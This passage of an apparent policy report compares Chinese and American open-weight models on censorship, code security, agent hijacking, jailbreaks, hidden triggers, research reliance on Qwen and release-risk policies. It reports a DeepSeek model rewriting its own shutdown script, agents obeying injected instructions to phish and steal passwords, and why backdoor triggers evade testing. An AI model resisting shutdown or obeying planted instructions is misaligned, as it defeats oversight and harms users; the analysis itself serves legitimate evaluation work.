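| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Help with cyberattacks | Closed models with their filters off |

Only two of the five reports cover political content, and both date from 2025. gpt-oss is the only American open model in any of them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which summarises the first report, combines the American models' results into one figure for each test of behaviour, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did. In December, CAISI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 Thinking on ability and downloads, but not on political content.

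### Political content

NIST reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. In CAISI's later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with an average of about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A Brazilian hospital using Kimi in Portuguese would probably see few of these talking points.

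Many censorship tests count refusals. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* cites a test of nine models in which Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of 145 political questions and Western models refused 0% to 3%. Refusal counts can miss propaganda, because a model that gives it has still answered. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored and other companies' models did not treat as unsafe. In 97% of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It openly refused the rest.

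For the most recent broad comparison, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions to 25 models in five languages and scored how far each answer leaned toward Beijing. The study was done for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, but other recent Chinese models rarely did, and often endorsed the Chinese government's positions instead. They could also be critical of China. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited the United Nations.

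Ozerov's ranking is more useful here than CAISI's reports because it includes American open models. DeepSeek-R1 leaned furthest toward Beijing. Inkling, from Thinking Machines, was near the other end, between two Claude models. But Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning leaned further toward Beijing than Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro. A buyer who wants a model without Chinese political content would usually do better with an American one, but would still have to check the particular model.

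Most American models also gave answers more favourable to China when Ozerov asked in Chinese, though the change was much smaller than in Chinese models. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes research that traces part of this effect to state media in the training data. American developers also train on text from the Chinese internet, so they can unintentionally train some of its politics into their models.

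Chinese developers also have legal reasons to shape their models' answers, since China's rules for generative AI ban content that incites subversion of the state. But those rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) found no provision specifically about publishing weights. Developers may release the same restricted models abroad because they don't want to train a separate version for foreigners.

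A developer's own instructions would be the clearest sign of deliberate training. In *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), researchers at the China Media Project tried to extract such instructions from Qwen3 by asking about China's international reputation and making the model begin its reasoning with a line about remembering its fine-tuning. Qwen3 then described guidelines for giving a positive answer, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). This is weak evidence, because a model that has to begin by recalling its training may invent plausible guidelines.

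A developer's online service can add censorship beyond the model's own. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will write material for influence campaigns. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for requests critical of China than for harmless ones, but Moonshot's service had blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests before the model could answer. Those blocks, which a downloaded copy of K3 would not have, could account for up to 27.5 points of the drop. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests and 18% of those critical of China. A test that counted every refusal as good behaviour would give both companies' models higher scores for censorship.

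For most business uses the political answers will never come up. Ozerov found that Chinese models usually leaned less toward Beijing when he ran them inside software for coding agents. But he also found that in routine work some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, added official terms that imply Taiwan is part of China, which a user might not notice.

### Whether fine-tuning removes it

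Anyone with a model's weights can try to train the political censorship out of it. Interpretic AI published a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B in October 2026, and anoni.net reports the company's results. Interpretic used another language model to judge answers to 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, and it rated 98 of the original model's answers as censored, compared with 4 of the modified model's. Interpretic has not named the judging model or published its method. Still, the drop is large enough that the modification probably removed most of the overt censorship, though uncensored answers can also be wrong.

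Attempts to remove censorship can also fail without the developer noticing. Perplexity described its version of R1 as uncensored, but *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a copy Perplexity had compressed to eight bits per weight refused ten groups of topics that the full version discussed. Perplexity had tested the full version during development but was serving customers the compressed one. A company should therefore test the exact version it plans to use.

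Most people who adapt a Chinese model are not trying to change its political answers. Fine-tuning Qwen on a hospital's medical notes, for example, does not train it to answer differently about Taiwan. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Japanese derivatives of Chinese models kept Chinese political positions. Ozerov found less political bias in some Qwen derivatives, but the original model's positions could still reappear.

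Distillation gives less consistent results. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by training existing models, including Meta's Llama, on R1's answers. Naseh and colleagues found only limited censorship in these versions. But CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that political triggers often affected the Llama-based version's code more than R1's. An American base model can therefore still be subject to Chinese influence if a later developer trains it on a Chinese model's answers.

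### Code written for politically sensitive clients

CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave R1 fifty programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, the description of the client. With no client named, 19% of the programs had serious vulnerabilities. When the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike used the raw weights, so DeepSeek's online filters could not have caused the difference.

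Lawfare rightly complains that CrowdStrike gave a figure for only this one scenario. CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions and collected 250 programs for each, so the two percentages amount to about 48 and 68 faulty programs. With that many descriptions, luck alone could produce one gap of that size. More persuasively, several of the significant effects involved Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, all especially sensitive subjects for Beijing. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning the program in detail, while Western models almost always wrote it.

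CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this made its work worse in general. Researchers call such side effects emergent misalignment. The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it.

Two later studies found a similar problem in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed American model. When the client was an American government agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. Two other Chinese models' scores rose by 5% and 20%, Kimi K2.5's stayed the same and Claude's fell by 18%. So the problem was much worse in Qwen3-Coder than in the other Chinese models tested. Hirundo, a company that repairs open models, had Qwen3-Coder write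 the same web service repeatedly. According to anoni.net, attacks succeeded against 70% of the versions written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of eleven tasks, so the average gap across tasks is probably smaller.

Both companies have something to gain from alarming results. Hirundo sells repairs, and Booz Allen, a large government contractor, sells testing and recommends a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. Booz Allen also overstates one finding in *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)*, which describes pairs of requests that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia. The appendix reports that Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases", but its own chart shows no model refusing more than 80% of the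 time.

These results are a good reason for an American defence contractor to avoid Qwen3-Coder, but a weaker reason to expect an American open model to do better. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) comes closest to testing whether one would. An automatic scanner flagged problems in about 5.7% of programs by gpt-oss-120b, with no systematic pattern across users' demographic traits. But the study didn't vary users' politics. A fair test would test gpt-oss and Ergo with the same clients that Booz Allen used for Qwen.

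### Agents that follow an attacker's instructions

An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document, hoping an AI agent will read and obey them. NIST reports that agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

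By July 2026 at least one Chinese developer had done much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available attacks succeeded against the model. When CAISI used an automated system to search for stronger attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American models. The 2025 result therefore no longer describes all Chinese models. A company choosing an open model for an agent that summer might have been safer with GLM-5.2 than with an untested American one.

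### Why a hidden trigger is hard to rule out

A developer could in principle train a model to behave well until it receives a particular phrase and then, for example, write code with a flaw that the developer knows how to exploit. Ordinary testing would probably miss this. If a tester tries 100,000 typical prompts without seeing a problem, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 similar prompts would cause one. That is reassuring about accidental problems, but a developer could deliberately choose a phrase that no tester would type. Testers couldn't try every phrase either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10<sup>47</sup> ten-word sequences.

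Experts also cannot read a model's weights the way they read a program's source code, because the model's behaviour is spread across billions of numbers rather than written as instructions they can follow.

Researchers can sometimes find unusual behaviour by looking at a model's activations, the values it computes while processing a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the base version of Qwen2.5 to match the activations of the finished assistant on harmless text. The two models then matched on other subjects too, but still differed sharply on politically sensitive Chinese topics. Llama 2 showed no such difference under the same procedure. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified internal features in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 linked to agreement with the Chinese government.

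These methods are promising, but in this case researchers already knew what to look for. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) lists twelve topics for testing Chinese models, including Tiananmen Square, Tibet and Xi Jinping. Nobody has a similar list for finding a secret trigger in a Chinese or American model. Published training data would help investigators search for triggers.

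A hidden trigger is hard to rule out, but that is not evidence that one exists. CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. Hirundo could not determine whether anyone had intended the flaws in Qwen3-Coder's work, and Booz Allen saw no backdoors and had no proof of intent. A trigger would be useful to an attacker only if they could get the phrase to the model, which would be difficult on an isolated computer but much easier with an agent that reads web pages. A defence ministry may reasonably refuse to take even a small chance, but a shop that uses Qwen to sort complaints faces far less risk.

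### Harmful requests

In CAISI's first evaluation, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards. The American models answered 8%. A Cisco test in early 2025 suggests that much of this gap may reflect a difference between open and closed models. SecurityWeek reports that Cisco's automated attack worked on all fifty harmful prompts tested on DeepSeek-R1. Cisco put its success rate against Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B at 96%, far higher than against OpenAI's o1.

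GLM-5.2 had a more mixed record in 2026. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. That willingness is dangerous when a criminal uses the model, though a similar willingness made it useful to Hugging Face in July. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models.

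CAISI tested the American models as the public uses them, with their companies' extra filters on, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without such filters. This is a fair comparison of what a criminal can get from each, but not of how well the developers trained their models. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss also gets it without OpenAI's online filters.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a Concordia AI test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. DeepSeek's new policy requires separate approval for online use and for publishing weights.

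*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, whose filters the testers had turned off to measure ability. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

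## How far academic AI research depends on Qwen

By 2026 more research papers used Alibaba's Qwen than any other open-weight model family. Nathan Lambert's case for American open models rests partly on this reliance. The reliance is also a scientific problem, as became clear in mid-2025, when researchers showed that some promising training methods worked well on Qwen but often failed on other models.

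### How many papers use Qwen

Download counts are a poor guide to research. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, counted papers instead. The study searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of models, then used trained classifiers to separate authors who had used a model in their research from those who only mentioned one. It found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model. This is how often the main families appeared in the 2026 papers:

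| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Across both groups, about 48% of the papers used Qwen and 30% used Llama. Researchers took up Qwen quickly. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of research findings about models, shows that papers at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, mostly analysed Llama, GPT and Mistral. Those papers were due in the autumn of 2024, just after Qwen 2.5 came out.

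Dunivin's figures don't show how many papers use Qwen as a base model, because they count every kind of use the same, whether a psychologist has Qwen sort survey answers or a computer scientist retrains it. Dunivin also doesn't give Qwen's share in each field, though computer science is the main subject of 56% of the single-family papers and 71% of the others.

Much of the use is also in China. Dunivin estimated that, among 2026 papers relying on a single model family, 37.1% of those with a first or last author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight family, after adjusting for subject and date. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9.2% used a Chinese open-weight family and 18.5% used a non-Chinese open-weight family. These estimates are rough, because Dunivin could identify the authors' institutions for only about 40% of the single-family Qwen papers from 2026. Even so,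 American science as a whole probably depends on Qwen much less than the table suggests. The dependence is most serious in research on training models to reason.

### Why researchers chose it

Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes, and a university can afford to experiment on the small ones. The experiments in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and each ran for at most a day on four high-end GPUs, which costs less than $200 at two dollars an hour per GPU. The range of sizes also lets researchers check whether an effect changes as models grow. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compares ways of choosing training problems on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. One method lowered the average score by 0.8 points on the smallest model and raised it by 1.2 points on the largest, but with only three runs at each of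 those sizes, the difference could be chance.

The licences are rarely an obstacle. China Daily reported that of 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters, 59% used the Apache 2.0 licence, 22% used the similarly permissive MIT licence, and none allowed only non-commercial use. Alibaba also publishes many Qwen models as they were before it trained them to act as assistants, which suits scientists who study that training. Lambert thinks Chinese developers make these choices deliberately. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research in the U.S*, he says they are competing for Western developers' attention and cites Qwen as well suited to research.

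Qwen's skill at mathematics and programming also makes it useful for research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program rewards those that match the known solution, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A model that never finds the right answer earns no rewards and learns nothing, but Qwen finds enough right answers to learn from. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, it also showed the largest gains on standard mathematics tests. That gave researchers a worse reason to choose it, since a method that adds twenty points to Qwen's score is easier to publish than one that adds two to Llama's.

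### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen 2.5 specialised in mathematics, using the usual procedure but with bad feedback. Most of them worked at the University of Washington, and Lambert was a co-author. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
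|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (each answer had a 50% chance) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen at random improved it nearly three quarters as much as rewarding it for correct answers. The same bad rewards did little for Meta's Llama 3 or for Olmo 2, a fully open family from Ai2, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues then tested two methods that other researchers had recently published, one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer and one that trains it on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen but often failed on the other families.

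Shao and colleagues favoured an explanation based on Qwen's tendency to write Python code. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. After training with bad rewards, it wrote code in over 90%. To test the idea, the researchers made each model begin its answer by saying it would use Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. The random rewards had apparently improved Qwen's results by making it write code more often, without teaching it any mathematics.

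Random rewards should push each word's probability up as often as down, but they may still strengthen a model's habits because of a limit in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO discards any push that would take a probability further outside a band around its previous value, typically 20% either side. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word with a probability of 0.85. The top of its band is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so GRPO never discards an upward push. The bottom is 0.68, and below that GRPO discards downward pushes but keeps upward ones. On average, the word becomes more likely. A word with a probability of 0.5 can reach both ends of its band, 0.4 and 0.6, so the limit doesn't favour upward pushes in the same way. Training on random rewards therefore reinforces whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues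 removed the limit, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

### Test problems Qwen had already seen

Wu and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, suspected that Qwen had also memorized test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the whole question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen could not complete any of the problems in a set released in 2025, after Qwen 2.5 came out.

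Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding answers at random made its training unstable without reliable gains, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined its performance. They concluded that contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

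A model could hardly complete half of a test's problems word for word unless it had seen them in training. It is less certain that memory explains most of the gains from bad rewards. Long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, so random rewards could fail on one and help on the other for reasons unrelated to memory. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which exact recall cannot explain. Lambert suggested in Interconnects that Alibaba had trained the model on problems with the same wording and different numbers, but said nobody could be sure without the training data.

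Some of the gains may not have been real. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's score before training was much higher when they asked the questions without the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model up to that score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of *Spurious Rewards* and several related papers, arguing that training should at least beat what simple prompting achieves alone.

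The most detailed follow-up, by Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), supports the memory explanation. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, they took a Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with spurious rewards and copied its internal activations into the original model, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the answers it got right only after that training. They traced the retrieval of memorised answers to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the model's scores on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons there. Qwen3-8B showed signs of the same contamination, but Llama and Olmo did not. However, they counted every problem the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised, though it may have solved some for other reasons.

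Other studies suggest that the effect isn't unique to Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that bad rewards also helped Llama, though only on two kinds of task, in which it hardly ever wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards improved some Olmo 2 checkpoints. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), an October review, lists three competing explanations (the coding habit, contamination and the model's general strength) and describes the question as open.

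### What a result on one family can show

If a student invents a training method that raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 20 points, the method may have taught the model to reason better, or it may have brought out something the model had already learned from Alibaba's training, such as a memorised solution or a habit of writing code. The score would be the same in either case, and training with random rewards has raised it by slightly more than 20 points. The student can't check directly by searching Qwen's training data for the test problems and for worked solutions in Python, because Alibaba keeps that data secret. The student can instead repeat the experiment on new problems and on a model family with different training data. If the gain disappears, the student has learned mainly about Qwen rather than about the method.

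The secrecy also weakens attempts to defend Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training problems are free of contamination because none appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. That is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the list.

Testing a method on a second Qwen model helps somewhat, since the models differ. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that did well on Qwen 2.5 but worse than competing methods on Qwen3. Before any training, Qwen 2.5 completed close to 40% of the tasks on one test, compared with under 10% for Qwen3. But two models from the same company may share much of their training data, so similar results on both are weak evidence that a finding is general.

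The problem extends to safety research. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments in which Llama 3.1 8B, unlike Qwen models of similar size, did not readily learn to cheat its reward system even after researchers primed it to. Someone who studied only one of these model families could therefore misjudge how easy it is to produce such cheating in other models.

### Whether researchers have changed their habits

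Shao and colleagues warned in June 2025 against relying on Qwen as the "de facto choice", and Wu and colleagues repeated the advice a month later. Qwen's position in research doesn't seem to have weakened since. Dunivin describes its share as still rising in the first half of 2026, while Llama's share of papers using several families fell to 41.3% from a peak of 58.7% in 2024. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026), a count by a company that sells search tools, differs from Dunivin in putting Llama ahead. In the quarter to 24 August, 1.92% of new AI papers on a large preprint site named Llama in the title or abstract and 1.30% named Qwen. Keenable's count is the weaker measure, because authors often name their base model only in the body of a paper, but it also shows Qwen rising and Llama down from its peak.

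Individual papers show a similar pattern. In June, *BV-Blend* (2026) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself for its main experiments, a year after the warnings, though it also checked the results on a Llama model. In October, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Li, 2026) studied what reinforcement learning adds to a model, mainly using a small Qwen3 model.

The share of papers that used more than one model family looks healthier, having grown from 45% in 2023 to 64% in 2026. But that share would include a paper that trains only Qwen and has GPT mark the answers, so it is weak evidence of how many training methods researchers test on several families. Dunivin expects gpt-oss and newer Kimi models to become more common, since published papers lag behind the models scientists currently use.

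### Whether an American family would solve the problem

Switching every laboratory from Qwen to Ergo would not solve the scientific problem. Without access to Ergo's training data, researchers would not know which tests the data included or which behaviours Amazon had trained into the model. They were in much the same position with Llama in 2024. Wu and colleagues found far less memorisation in Llama than in Qwen, but they had to run experiments on both models to learn this.

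A strong American model family would still give researchers a second place to test results, even if its training data stayed secret, because its developers would probably have made different choices from Alibaba's. It would need to be good enough at mathematics for the experiments to work, come in small sizes and include versions released without assistant training. It would not need to be better than Qwen, and if it were so much better that researchers abandoned Qwen, they would again depend on one family. The scientific case therefore supports having several good families from any country, preferably including some with published data, and gives little support to the goal of outcompeting China.

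Chinese scientists did much of the work that revealed Qwen's faults. Researchers at Fudan measured the contamination, and two of the researchers who traced it inside the model work for Alibaba. This is some evidence against the fear that a Chinese base model would discourage open criticism, at least on an apolitical subject like mathematics tests.

### Access, funding and the direction of research

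Relying on China carries some risks, but a halt to Chinese releases threatens academics less than start-ups, because academics mostly use small models and China's proposed export controls target top-ranked ones. Alibaba's own choices may matter more. In 2025 it withheld the base versions (those not yet trained as assistants) of its largest dense and largest mixture-of-experts Qwen3 models, which limited what scientists could do with them.

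American funding rules could also cut researchers off from Qwen. The House committees' proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work could affect university laboratories that do research under defence contracts, but most academic scientists rely on grants, which are legally separate. If Congress also barred Chinese models from grant-funded work, American researchers would lose Qwen, which much of the recent work on reasoning uses, and would find it harder to check Chinese results.

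China's influence over the direction of research is easier to see in training methods than in the choice of base model. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) found that only 37 of 1,598 proposed methods had been added to any of seven widely used open-source programs for reinforcement learning. GSPO, a method from the Qwen team, was added to one of them within three days of publication and is now in all seven. At least seven of the 13 recent methods found in three or more of the programs came from Chinese companies, including ByteDance and MiniMax.

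This gives the developers of those methods influence, since anyone who uses these programs can adopt a method by changing a setting. But the influence seems to come largely from publishing research done at a scale that universities can't afford. Among the papers that Pan compared, 41% of those whose methods were added to a program involved training a model with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10% of the rest. American companies also benefit from the published research. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with a method that first appeared in the report on Ring-1T, a model from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss, by contrast, gives no detail about its reinforcement learning, so gpt-oss could become as common in research papers as Qwen without giving OpenAI similar influence over how others train their models.

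## Whether the competition raises the level of capability that American developers release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers compared how much the model could help someone plan a biological attack with how much three of the best existing open-weight models could, all of them Chinese. The more capable those models were, the easier it was for OpenAI to justify releasing its own.

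A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. This is a sensible basis for a single decision, because a second model that is no more dangerous than the first gives criminals little new capability. But each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next release. If American companies publish any model that adds little risk beyond the best Chinese model, and Chinese companies do the same in return, their competition could greatly increase the dangerous capability available to everyone in small steps, whichever country wins.

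### How small steps add up

Suppose testers score dangerous capability from 0 to 100 and the best open-weight model scores 50. American and Chinese developers both follow a rule that a new model may score at most 2 points above the best one already available. An American company publishes a model that scores 52, a Chinese company answers with one that scores 54, and they continue to take turns. After ten releases, attackers can download a model that scores 70, which is 20 points higher than before, even though no release added more than 2 points.

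A fixed ceiling would limit the total increase in scores, whereas the 2-point rule limits only the size of each increase. If companies in both countries could not publish a model that scored above 60, they would have to stop after five releases, even if someone else had already published a stronger model.

Released capability could climb without competition between two countries, because a company could compare each new model with its own last one. Competition speeds up the climb by adding developers and letting each compare its new model with the others' models too. Developers who follow no rule can speed it up further. If a Chinese company jumped from 50 to 60 in one release, the rule would let an American company publish a model at 62 immediately. The baseline never falls, because developers cannot recall published weights.

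In this example, the harm from an American release depends on how Chinese developers respond. If Chinese models would gain 2 points every three months anyway, an American model 2 points ahead gives attackers that level of help three months early. The effect would be larger if Chinese companies responded by publishing stronger models than they had planned. DeepSeek's tiered risk policy would make that easier, though its rule for models that match the best closed ones sets a rough limit on how strong its published models can be.

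### The two tests that gpt-oss passed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, as released, did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because attackers can modify an open-weight model, OpenAI also asked two further questions:

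- Could someone fine-tune gpt-oss until it reached High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity?
- Would publishing it significantly advance what open models could do in biology?

The first question sets an absolute test, while the second compares gpt-oss with other open models. If the Chinese models had been much weaker, gpt-oss could have passed the first test and failed the second.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI looked for the answers. They played the part of a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. For biology, they trained it further on specialist material and on searching the web. For cybersecurity,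 they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. They then compared the modified gpt-oss with other models:

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, a closed model below High | One point ahead on one internal test, behind on the other three | Level or behind on every test |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | Level or slightly ahead on three internal tests, significantly ahead on the fourth | Not compared |

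OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that even the modified model did not reach High. OpenAI also answered no to the second question, because on most of the biology tests at least one existing open model came close to the modified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The finding that gpt-oss fell below the threshold is fairly convincing, since it rarely beat a closed model that was also below it. But OpenAI judged its own model against its own standard, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker with better data or tools might get more capability from the model. The threshold was also close, since OpenAI had begun a month earlier to treat ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as High in biology.

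The relative result is harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add, which errs on the side of caution. But they compared only test scores, which errs in the other direction. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single high-end GPU, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are each more than five times its size, so an attacker who couldn't afford to run either of them might be able to run gpt-oss. The researchers acknowledge that their method leaves out ease of use.

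It is also unclear how large an advance can be and still count as "small". In further biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. Ten steps of that size would add 30 to 50 points, though the steps would have to shrink as scores approached the maximum. The gain over the best open model may have been smaller, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests. Since the margin of error on some of OpenAI's tests is several points, nobody could reliably enforce a rule that allowed a gain of only 2 points.

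Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could otherwise "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels". OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss, so the marginal test was an additional requirement and did not make the release easier to justify. The escalation would begin if a company accepted a high absolute risk because the marginal risk was low.

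Developers will also find an absolute limit harder to respect as their models improve. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. A company that wanted to publish a much better general model without crossing the threshold would need a more effective method, such as the stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

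### What the companies' rules say about rivals

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, could make OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on what competitors release. If OpenAI can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same area. (A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat.) The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

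Fortune (2025) described this as a willingness to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower, because it lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards but not drop them. That distinction matters less for open weights. OpenAI's protections for a High model can include training it to refuse, monitoring how people use it and giving access only to trusted users. Once the weights are public, OpenAI cannot monitor use or restrict access, and anyone can undo the refusal training. OpenAI could therefore hardly publish a High model's weights under its normal standard, but the clause might let it lower that standard.

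The condition that OpenAI must remain more protective than its rival would then be a weak check. If a Chinese company had published a model with High capability that refused few harmful requests, an American model that refused more of them would be better protected only until someone retrained it. The main check would be the first condition, which tests marginal risk by requiring that the change not meaningfully increase overall risk.

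OpenAI's thresholds mostly don't change when a rival releases a better model. In biology, the framework compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, so later Chinese progress cannot change the baseline. The cybersecurity threshold has no date. A model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, so someone could argue that once a Chinese model has removed a bottleneck, an equally capable American model would not count as High. OpenAI probably didn't intend this reading, because elsewhere it says that it tracks harms people could not cause without frontier AI, but adding a date to the threshold would rule it out.

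Meta's wording has changed more. Its 2025 framework based thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as a large biological attack.

Read naturally, Meta's phrase could describe only the first model to make an attack possible. If Alibaba had already published such a model, an equally capable one from Meta would not be unique. Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* criticised that word for narrowing the thresholds and for being unclear. The word did not govern every decision, however. According to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*, Meta also promised not to release a "high" risk model in its current state, and a model could reach that level by giving attackers significant help.

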